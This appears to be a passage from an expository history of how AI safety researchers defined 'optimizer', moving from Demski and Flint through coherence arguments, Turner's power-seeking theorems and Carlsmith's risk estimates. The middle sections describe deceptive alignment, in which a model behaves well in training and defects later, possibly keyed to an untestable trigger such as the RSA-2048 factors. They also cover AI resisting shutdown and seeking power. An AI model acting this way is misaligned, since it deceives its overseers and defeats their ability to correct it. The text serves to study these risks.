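Demski's examples included a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat has both, and corrects the temperature when it is off. Plants are like very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things with no visible target stored anywhere. A guided missile may use a simple model of where its target is to calculate how to hit it, but if it steers by fixed formulas, it has no goal in Hubinger's sense. A chess program is a controller, because every move in a game counts, but it picks each move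 by selection. Demski thought that this was the best known way to build a powerful controller, and that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before they reach that stage.

The omission could matter for AI risk. Demski suggested that a controller without internal search might still pursue the wrong thing powerfully. It would not plan a betrayal, though, because that kind of planning involves search.

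He failed to draw a sharp line between selection and control. For example, someone choosing between slot machines can go back to any machine at any time, as in selection, but every pull costs or pays real money, as in control. By the end he was considering whether the two words describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and he wrote that he was probably "still somewhat confused".

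### Solving a problem and changing the world

Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, drew a simpler distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). A system may be an optimizer because it solves an optimization problem, or because it reliably pushes its environment in some direction. Skalse called the first kind "optimizer_1" and the second "optimizer_2". They correspond to the search and steering senses of the word, and a system can be one without being the other.

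His example of search without steering was a linear-program solver, which finds the highest value of a simple formula under simple limits. Say a bakery earns $2 on a loaf and $3 on a cake. A loaf takes one hour of oven time and a cake takes two. The bakery has eight hours of oven time and can sell at most six loaves. The solver finds that six loaves and one cake earn the most, $15. If someone connected the solver's output to a robot's motors, there would be no reason to expect the robot to push the world in any particular direction.

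Skalse's example of steering without search was a simple reinforcement learning agent that stores what it has learned in a table. After enough training, the agent systematically pushes its environment towards high reward without running an optimization algorithm internally. He suggested calling such systems "consequentialist" or "goal-directed" instead of using the ambiguous word "optimizer".

The example depends on what the table contains. If it lists one move for each position, the agent only has to look up that move. But many such agents store a score for every move and pick the move with the highest score. This involves comparing options, and the definition in terms of search doesn't specify how much comparison counts as search.

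### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed a definition that ignores a system's internal workings. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing being changed and whatever is changing it.

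One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the value of $x$ that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$. The slope of that function is $4x(x^2-2)$, and at each step the program subtracts the slope times a step size from its current estimate. Flint used a step size of 0.001, which takes the estimate from 1 to only 1.004. With a step size of 0.05 it moves faster:

| Step | Estimate | Slope | Next estimate |
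|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −2.688 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.334 | −1.171 | 1.393 |
| *Someone overwrites the estimate with 2* | | | |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −2.688 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.334 | −1.171 | 1.393 |

The disturbance sets the program back three steps, and then it continues towards 1.414. Most software would not recover this way. If someone overwrites an important variable while a web server is answering a request, the server will probably crash or give a wrong answer.

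Flint describes the basin as every number the variable can hold, which is not quite right. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program converges to −1.414, whose square is also 2. If they overwrite it with 0, the slope is zero and the program stops. But his definition doesn't require an unlimited basin, and he points out that every real basin has an edge.

The same definition covers a team of builders, who will replace a wall that someone removes overnight, and a tree, which keeps growing after it loses a branch. It excludes billiard balls, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. It also excludes the bottle cap, because the water only stays where it already was, and a molecule that gets outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

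Flint compared optimizing systems in three respects:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, the system can recover from. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley by itself, but a robot with the goal of getting it there could also lift it over a barrier.
- Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase, but not for a tree.
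- Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few bits of memory could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, while no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place.

Flint declined to answer Filan's question about the liver. He argued that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system for making money, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. In his view, asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Others still had a use for the narrower word "optimizer". *Optimization*, an entry in the research group Dovetail's wiki, reserves it for cases where we can attribute the optimization to a particular region of the system, and notes that the field's terminology "has not yet settled down".

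A reviewer on LessWrong noted, as Flint had, that his concept is close to what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer's main complaint was that the concept leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore this ability, bacteria and runaway global warming count as "optimization risks" alongside AI, although they call for quite different solutions. That seems right as a criticism of using the definition to mark out AI risk, but the definition still describes what builders, trees and the square-root program have in common.

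### Six systems compared

The table applies each definition to the same six systems. The game-player is a trained lookup table with one move for each position. A dagger (†) marks a verdict stated in the source, and the other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| System | The results test that Filan rejected | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | Demski: selection or control | Skalse: search or steering | Flint: returns to target |
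|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes† | No† | Hardly even control† | Neither | No† |
| Thermostat | Yes | No† | Control† | Steering | Yes, together with the room |
| Linear-program solver | Yes, for the quality of its answer | Yes | Selection | Search† | Yes, if it recovers from a changed estimate |
| Simple trained game-player | Yes | No† | Control | Steering† | Yes, from positions where it can still win |
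| Tree | Yes | No† | Control† | Steering | Yes† |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes† | Control, with selection inside† | Both | Yes, from positions where it can still win |

Everything passes the results test, which is why Filan wanted a better one. The other definitions differ most on the thermostat, the game-player and the tree, which steer without searching. The solver does search, but it passes Flint's test only because its target is a state of its own computer's memory, so passing doesn't show that it steers anything outside the computer.

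### Bostrom's search software

Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk confuse the two senses. His main example was a passage on page 153 of *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom imagines software meant only as a tool. Its search methods become sophisticated enough to manage the search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. While looking for a plan that meets its internal criterion, the software might find one that begins with acquiring more computing power and "the elimination of potential interrupters (such as human beings)".

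Skalse objected that Bostrom starts with a strong optimizer in the search sense and ends with one in the steering sense, without explaining how the first becomes the second. A program can run an optimization algorithm without choosing its outputs for their effect on the world. Skalse knew of no good argument that a powerful solver would unexpectedly start choosing them that way. He thought parts of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness*, which Karnofsky had found vague, made the same unexplained shift.

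An online reading group had already discussed this section of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, which includes the question "Are search processes and goals basically the same?"

Several people defended Bostrom in the comments on Skalse's post. One argued that every optimizer in the search sense is also one in the steering sense, because programs run on physical computers, which are part of the world and never completely isolated from the rest of it. Skalse had anticipated this objection. He asked readers to compare a computer that solves large linear programs very fast with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may well be the better solver, so power is not what distinguishes them.

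Another commenter described how a leak might matter, using the example of an AI that searches for whichever program will give it an answer soonest. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves, use them to reach a nearby router, steal money online and order faster hardware. The AI would choose that program if it really would produce the answer sooner. Skalse replied that this depends on how the system is designed. The commenter agreed and described a design that would avoid the problem, in which the AI scores programs with a fixed formula for estimating running time, not by how soon the answer actually arrives.

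The exchange suggests that Bostrom's passage leaves out three conditions: the software's options have to include actions that affect people, the software has to predict those effects, and something has to carry out the plan it picks. A solver that only decides which region of a mathematical space to explore next meets none of them, while software that can run any command on a computer with internet access might meet all three. Bostrom wrote only that the software "might" produce such a plan, so his conclusion may be true of some designs, but a more sophisticated search is not enough to make it true.

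Hubinger replied differently. He agreed that a solver will not generally modify itself into something that steers the world, and thought that old discussions of daemons were often confused about this. But a training process can make that change from outside, and he considered it very likely that in many cases training would first produce an optimizer in the search sense and later turn it into one in the steering sense. This prediction, if correct, fills the gap Skalse identified for trained networks, but it doesn't support the passage about software that changes as it runs.

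Hubinger preferred to use "optimizer" for the search sense, and defined an agent as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. This is much narrower than the textbook definition, because it excludes thermostats and game-players that look up their moves. It also excludes Karnofsky's tool, which searches over plans for a person to read, unless the tool also searches over what to display. One commenter pointed out that Hubinger's agents are a special case of optimizers in the search sense, so "agent" doesn't cover everything that steers.

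### Deceptive alignment

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Hubinger and colleagues used their new terms to explain how ordinary training might produce such a system without anyone programming a goal into it. They called this *deceptive alignment*. The argument is hard to state with a single word such as "goal", because it needs two objectives, one that training rewards and another that the network itself uses.

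In their example, an agent can go to corner A or corner B of a grid in each of five runs. Training rewards reaching A, but the agent's objective is to reach B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training replaces its objective with reaching A, so it reaches B only once. An agent that knows all this will go to A in the first two runs, as training rewards, and then to B in the other three.

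The paper lists three conditions for this to happen:

1. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. An agent that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.
2. The agent must have some idea that training is selecting it, and for what.
3. The agent must expect the threat of modification to end. If training never stopped, it would gain nothing by waiting.

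With only one run after training, either strategy would reach B once, so the agent would have no reason to prefer deception.

On AXRP, Hubinger used an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to explain why such a system would be hard to catch. RSA-2048 is a very large number with two prime factors, which nobody had been able to find. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors, which it would take as a sign that it was no longer in training. Its trainers couldn't test it by showing it the factors, because they couldn't find them, but the model could easily check a correct answer.

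Hubinger and colleagues argued that deception might be likely after long training in varied environments. Far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data. Once a network understands what training rewards and acts accordingly, training puts little pressure on its objective to change, so a wrong one may persist. The alternative, which they called internalization, is that training corrects the network's objective before this happens. They did not know which would be more common. In a footnote, they also acknowledged assuming that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, and said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for that.

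In the comments on Skalse's post, Hubinger related the two sets of terms. Pseudo-alignment, as in the example of the red doors, needs only an optimizer in the search sense, because every search has an objective, which may be the wrong one. Deceptive alignment seems to need the steering sense as well, because the network must choose its behaviour for the effect on its own future. The argument for deceptive alignment, the more alarming of the two, therefore depends on more assumptions about what training produces.

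### Does an imitator contain a schemer?

The same disagreement returned in a debate about imitation learning, where a network predicts what a person would do in each situation and then does it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, replied to six arguments that an advanced imitator could wipe out humanity. In most of these arguments, a routine inside the imitator takes control of the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goals.

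One argument, from *Dreams of Friendliness*, is that a very good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity, so the part of the predictor that directs its attention will try to gain control. Cohen and Hutter asked what that part would believe about the effects of its choices. In the simplest view that fits its experience, each choice changes a calculation, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. A view in which its choices could also affect the outside world, perhaps through a hardware fault, would be more complicated and have no evidence for it, so the predictor would have no reason to look for a way to influence the world. This also answers the commenter who brought up radio waves, at least for systems whose task ends with a prediction.

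Yudkowsky made a shorter argument in 2023. If a system can simulate a human planning something, the ability to plan must exist somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter accepted that, but denied that the planning routine would do anything dangerous. The routine might work out which keystrokes would send the emails and bank payments needed to get some computers manufactured, but nobody makes the computers until something sends them. The routine passes its plan to the rest of the network, which uses it to predict what a person would do. They also wrote that human planning is "a bit lazy", so an imitator has no need to simulate a planner that would use every available resource. They were denying that a system that searches for plans must also steer events, or that a system that plans must also maximize.

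They give three replies to the argument about deceptive alignment. First, Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, so they show little about imitators. Second, a planner inside an imitator would have no particular reason to believe that anything continues after the next change to the weights, and the first of the three conditions for deceptive alignment requires that belief. Third, a deceptive imitator must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, and throughout training the planner only approves that part's output. "A rock could do that," they wrote. Gradient descent should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or more useful.

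Cohen and Hutter did not consider this last point conclusive. The argument is clearest when the planner and the predictor use separate weights, and is more complicated when they share them. Like the argument it answers, it concerns what training will tend to find, and neither paper tested its prediction on a trained network. Separate experiments did look for search inside networks.

Cohen and Hutter also argued more directly that imitators would be safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that gained control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human. The claim about extinction is somewhat speculative, because there is no record of what people do with that much power. The claim about what humans are able to do is stronger, but it also implies a limit on how useful imitators can be.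 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and other colleagues, grants that imitation has many safety benefits, but objects that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates.

Companies train language models to do more than imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents whose training penalizes them for straying too far from a "base policy" that only predicts. The argument about imitators applies to the base policy but not to the further training, and Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious threat to human survival.

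## The risk argument without the utility maximizer, 2018 to 2026

From 2018 on, critics disputed both steps of the older arguments for AI risk. The first step was that a very capable AI would not leave itself open to exploitation, so it would act like an expected-utility maximizer. The second was that expected-utility maximizers seek resources and resist shutdown. This reasoning did not depend on how the AI was built, so it seemed to apply to trained networks whether or not they searched internally.

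### The twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that people can't infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it looks like an expected-utility maximizer. Any policy maximizes some utility function if utility can depend on whole histories, as Roko had noticed in 2008. Shah did accept the older argument's claim that an AI much smarter than people will look to them like an expected-utility maximizer, because they can't expect to spot inconsistencies that it would miss.

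Shah's examples included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Nobody can lure the robot into a bad series of trades, because no offer changes what it does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Shah used "goal-directed" for systems that pursue something, and relied on intuition for the term's meaning.

Shah answered the objection that such a robot isn't intelligent by saying that it might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and can work out how to bring about different outcomes, but isn't connected to the motors. He fully agreed that nobody would build this. If so, the reason to expect goal-directed AI is a fact about what people build, which no theorem about rationality can establish.

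Shah made an exception for a machine that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it. Such a function has to be fairly simple, and he expected simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. An AI with a stored utility function, as Omohundro described, could therefore still be dangerous.

Shah also revised the familiar warning that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. He preferred to say that a slightly incorrect *goal* can lead to catastrophe, because some small errors in a utility function do little harm. For example, a function might give 1 to some histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and by mistake give 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, but the worst result of that mistake would be a sore toe. An error is catastrophic when it concerns something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences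 are real.

In later comments, Shah described the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a way to compress a description of someone's choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to compare. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes describes all 45, and if they also obey the other axioms, ten numbers describe every choice between lotteries over those outcomes as well. The danger depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, and the theorem doesn't restrict that.

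### Pressure instead of proof

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez agreed with Shah that every object perfectly maximizes some utility function. But he argued that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. This is close to the prediction test Yudkowsky proposed in 2008. Fernandez's account of the word is sensible, but it gives no reason to expect that modelling advanced AI as a maximizer will be a good idea.

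Grace (2021) objected in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah had treated the matter as one of logical implication when it is one of probability. Coherence can make twitching robots less likely without ruling them out.

She also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. In one example, Assistant-Bot agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the bot wanted this sequence of deals. But if it really wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, then both the bot and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. After that change, it will stop accepting such deals.

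Grace guessed that repairing inconsistent preferences usually makes a system more goal-directed. For example, a system might value a red ball sometimes at 15 blue balls and sometimes at 10. If it buys at 15 and sells at 10, it loses 5 blue balls each time. The obvious repair is to settle on a price in between, say 12, so that the system wastes less and gets more of what it already wanted. The system could also become coherent by coming to value one exact sequence of trades, but that is much less likely.

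She did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in some standard tests, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture. The pressure applies only to systems that have something like preferences. One commenter thought the argument mainly lacked an account of which systems have goals, since every system counts as a maximizer if maximizing is defined by behaviour.

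Yudkowsky himself replied, in a 2026 comment on Shah's post, that almost any training that grades later results will penalize a system that pays to trade in circles. An observer could still call the system consistent by supposing that it likes trading in circles, but he argued that training would remove that preference too.

Another commenter answered that the argument for danger has two parts: a reason to think that an AI will care about outcomes, and a description of what a competent AI that cares about outcomes will do. Coherence arguments address only the second part. Yudkowsky's point about training is a good candidate for the first, but it is a prediction about how companies will train AI.

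The same commenter imagined a mock stock market for teenagers who don't care about their play money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would pass up many easy profits. The reply was that they would soon run out of money, and traders who did care would then set the prices. Competition does work that way when losers lose their influence, but a company that likes how its AI behaves can keep running it at a loss.

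### The egg and the wedding album

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, attacked the other step of the old argument. Writers on AI risk often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley checked the cited results and found that none shows this.

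- The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and a similar one by Leonard Savage connect expected utility to a list of axioms. Neither mentions exploitation.
- "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. They place no limits on its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.
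- Omohundro tried in 2007 to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities, and overlooked completeness.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which describe a series of trades that makes an agent poorer, like Omohundro's trips between cities. They are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money-pump argument for completeness and one for each of the other three axioms, but those three arguments all assume completeness. The money-pump case for the axioms therefore depends largely on whether there is a good money pump for completeness.

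An agent can violate completeness even if it always chooses something when it has to. Thornley distinguished two ways to have no preference between two things. Someone who is *indifferent* between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley called this second case a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out.

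No utility function fits this person, who prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but has no preference between the album and either of them. The egg with a dollar needs a higher utility than the egg alone, but if having no preference meant having equal utility, the album would need the same utility as both.

Now suppose the person owns the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers the album in exchange for both, and then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming. Neither swap goes against the person's preferences, so they might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

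Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option one has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the person refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't leave them worse off by their own standards, since they don't prefer the egg to the album. They can still end up with the album, or with the egg and the dollar, but never with the egg alone.

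The policy also never forces an agent with transitive preferences to act against those preferences, as long as the agent knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead. Suppose it did, and the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. B is worse than A, so the policy forbids B and the agent has to take C, although C is worse than B. Because the agent's preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

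The drawback of the policy is that it makes permissible choices depend on past ones. A person who owns the album may trade it for the egg alone, but not if they earlier gave up the egg and the dollar. An expected-utility maximizer ignores what it has already turned down. Taking past choices into account is unusual for a decision-maker, but an advanced AI could presumably remember them.

### Two replies and a toy theorem

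John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. They pictured such a system as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Members who can sign contracts with each other will agree in advance on trades that help them all on average, after which the committee acts as if it had a single utility function. Thornley replied that they had considered only one decision rule, under which the system compares each offer with what it has now and rejects it if any member objects. That rule leads to dominated strategies, but Thornley's own policy doesn't.

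In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem", which addresses Shah's complaint that every policy maximizes something. They considered an agent that moves between states deterministically and whose utility depends only on the final state. Say a robot can go to any of three rooms at each step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it ends in the red room, staying there was best only if red is at least as good as blue and green. The same is true of the other rooms, so the policy maximizes utility only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every other policy does too.

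The restriction to final states gives the claim "it maximizes utility" some content, because the claim now excludes some policies. But a robot loses no money by staying in a room, and behaving this way is incoherent only if the robot cares where it ends up.

Nate Soares suggested a basis for the argument that doesn't use utility. In "Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense" (2023), he used "wanting" to describe the behaviour of a system that keeps redirecting itself towards some target when it meets obstacles. Long tasks present many unexpected obstacles, so he expected that a system able to complete them would have to behave this way, whatever its internal workings.

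This is "optimizer" in the steering sense, and close to Flint's idea of returning to a target after a disturbance. It allows incomplete preferences and excludes the twitching robot, but it leaves open what the target is. An AI that is building a website may find a second server when the first one fails, then a third. This shows that its target is a finished website, but not that it has any target once the website is up.

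### Turner's theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues tried to prove instrumental convergence directly. They considered reinforcement learning agents whose reward depends on which state they are in. They measured the *power* of a state by how much reward an agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay in any one of them. Each of the four final states gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The average reward for being off is 0.5, while the average for the best of the three rooms is 0.75, so the corridor gives the robot more power. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy is to enter the corridor unless "off" has the highest reward of the four, which happens one time in four.

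The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't evenly spread. For any reward function on the four final states, entering the corridor is optimal in at least three quarters of the ways to rearrange the rewards among those states. Turner and colleagues proved the general version for environments with enough symmetry of this kind.

"Power" here means having options. In the example, a robot seeks power by staying on, without doing anything to anyone. The theorem is about *optimal* policies, so it still describes a maximizer, but one that maximizes reward. In 2024 Turner wrote that the paper had implicitly treated reward as the agent's goal, and that he sometimes fantasized about retracting it so that it would stop misleading people about what training produces.

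*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that also covers quantilizers, replaced the requirement of an optimal policy with *retargetability*, meaning that changing a system's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose a robot can end up switched off or in one of three rooms, and accepts any of these four states with a reward above 0.5. If only one state has such a reward, swapping the rewards around sends the robot to whichever state now has it. That state is a room in three quarters of the arrangements, so the robot usually stays on even though it isn't maximizing.

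Shah's agent that always takes the option starting with "A" ignores the rewards, so it is not retargetable in this way. The 2022 theorem therefore excludes this agent, which nobody worries about, but covers many systems that don't maximize.

The weak point is the word "most", which counts all settings equally. Engineers do not pick settings at random. If they want a robot that accepts shutdown, they can look for one in the remaining quarter. The theorem does not establish whether their training will find it.

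### Power as a larger set of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looked for a result that depends less on rewards and on the details of the environment. He assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he called "undeniably a substantive assumption". He was sceptical of defending it with arguments about exploitation, citing Thornley. His results apply to agents that maximize expected utility and leave open whether AIs will do so.

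Tarsney modeled ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He treated an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about. Survival hardly ever shrinks this set, because a dead agent is stuck with one lottery, and it could have got roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing.

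He considered four ways for one set to be larger than another:

- If the larger set contains the smaller one and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than not.
- If it extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.
- If it contains a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes relabelled, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may be no more likely.
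- If it extends that relabelled copy in every direction, the agent is again more likely to choose it than not.

His example for the third case has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), the first of which is the same as up with the first two probabilities swapped. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second. A random agent has a 50% chance of either preference, so the extra option has no effect on how likely it is to go down.

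Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will do. For example, an agent might face either of two situations with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

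| Agent | Utilities | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which situation gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

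These limits matter less if an AI could get close to *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any maximizer would find that attractive. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 if it behaves, 1 if it seizes power and 0 if it tries and fails. It will try if its chance of success is above 60%. If it expected 0.95 from behaving, its chance would have to be above 95%. Tarsney thought that we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for that much control.

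Tarsney didn't claim that gaining power means taking it from others, either. If friends ordering pizza will all accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer. He concluded that the old claim is partly true, and that real AIs might have goals nothing like random ones.

### Four restatements of the whole argument

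Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described it as a growing collection of services. One service might propose molecules, another might predict side effects and a third might plan a trial, each with a limited task and a limited time to do it. He argued that together they could reach superhuman ability at any task, including the development of new AI, without forming a single agent that pursues its own goal.

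Drexler's services extend Karnofsky's idea of a tool to the scale of an economy. Drexler didn't claim that this was safe. People could misuse the services or use them to build a dangerous agent. But if he was right, such an agent would exist only if people chose to build it, and they would already have very capable services to help them guard against it. Branwen's argument about competition also applies, since a company may find it cheaper to let one system run the whole project.

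Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, kept the agent and dropped the sharp definition. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he listed six traits that make a system more agentic:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges them by their outcomes.
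- Scale: it takes account of effects that are far away or in the distant future.
- Coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A route planner plans, but has no self-awareness and hardly any scale. An expected-utility maximizer with goals for the distant future ranks near the top on most of the traits. The older argument tried to derive coherence from rationality alone. Here coherence is one of six traits, and we have to observe how much of it a system has. However, the list doesn't specify how much of each trait is dangerous.

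The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a narrower answer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was concerned with systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and have "strategic awareness", meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people and their surroundings. These conditions don't require a system to find the best possible plan, but they include most of what Skalse found missing from Bostrom's story about search software.

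Carlsmith justified instrumental convergence in ordinary language. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so an agent that pursues a bad objective will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep it. He then estimated the chance of each step up to 2070:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
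|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control for good | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are guesses, but someone who rejects the conclusion can use them to point to the row they dispute. Shah's point that people will probably choose to build goal-directed systems belongs in the second row, and none of the rows is about coherence.

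Yudkowsky and Soares made the most alarming version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They relied on Soares's behavioural sense of "wanting", in which a machine can want things without maximizing expected utility. They argued that companies grow AI by training it to succeed at hard tasks, and that this training produces systems that act as if they want things. In their view, these systems will not end up wanting what their makers intended, and a superhuman one would get what it wants by using resources that people need.

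The last part of the argument applies only to a system that, like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, has at least one want that more resources would always serve and no other want strong enough to protect people. A system with many odd wants has many chances to meet the first condition.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that their critics had no standard argument for them to answer. They thought the book came closest to a canonical case, but that it offered vague theory, parables and analogies where they had hoped for evidence. They run a company that many in AI safety criticize, so they are not neutral, but they are right that the book's central claims are about systems that did not exist when it came out. The claim that training on long tasks produces persistence is easier to check, because anyone can put an obstacle in front of an AI and see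 whether it persists.

### Old premises and new ones

All of these authors except Drexler still described a dangerous agent, but what they required of it was different.

| Argument | Old premise | Replacement | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | The AI maximizes expected utility, whatever its goal | The AI makes plans for later outcomes and understands what power would do for it | Survival and resources help with most long-term goals. How far the AI goes to get them depends on its other goals and its chances of success |
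| Goal preservation | The AI stores a utility function and guards it | The AI cares about results after its next change and knows that people may change it | A reason to resist or deceive, but only for an AI that meets both conditions |
| Extreme outcomes | The AI maximizes a utility function that is slightly wrong | The AI has a goal that is wrong about something important, has no natural limit, and outweighs its other goals | A severe danger from a powerful AI of this kind, but not from every small error |

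The argument that an agent will preserve its goals changed the most. Omohundro's machine guarded a separate component that held its goals, but the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment doesn't need such a component.

Thornley's criticism also led to a proposal to train AIs to have a preferential gap between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow. An AI that is merely indifferent between the two will prefer whichever one gains even a tiny advantage, so it may resist shutdown today to make one more paperclip. An AI with a preferential gap still has no preference when one option becomes slightly better, so it has no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down. An expected-utility maximizer cannot have such gaps, so anyone who thought that every advanced AI must become one would have had no reason to try this training.

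### Maximizers in the theory of 2026

Theorists did not give up the older model. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe researchers who train an agent until its value function is similar enough to the human one, then let it optimize the world. An "optimizer", in their definition, takes a value function and a starting distribution over states of the world and shifts probability towards states with high value. How far it shifts depends on a number $k$, the agent's "optimizing power". One such optimizer gives each state $x$ the probability

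$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}},$$

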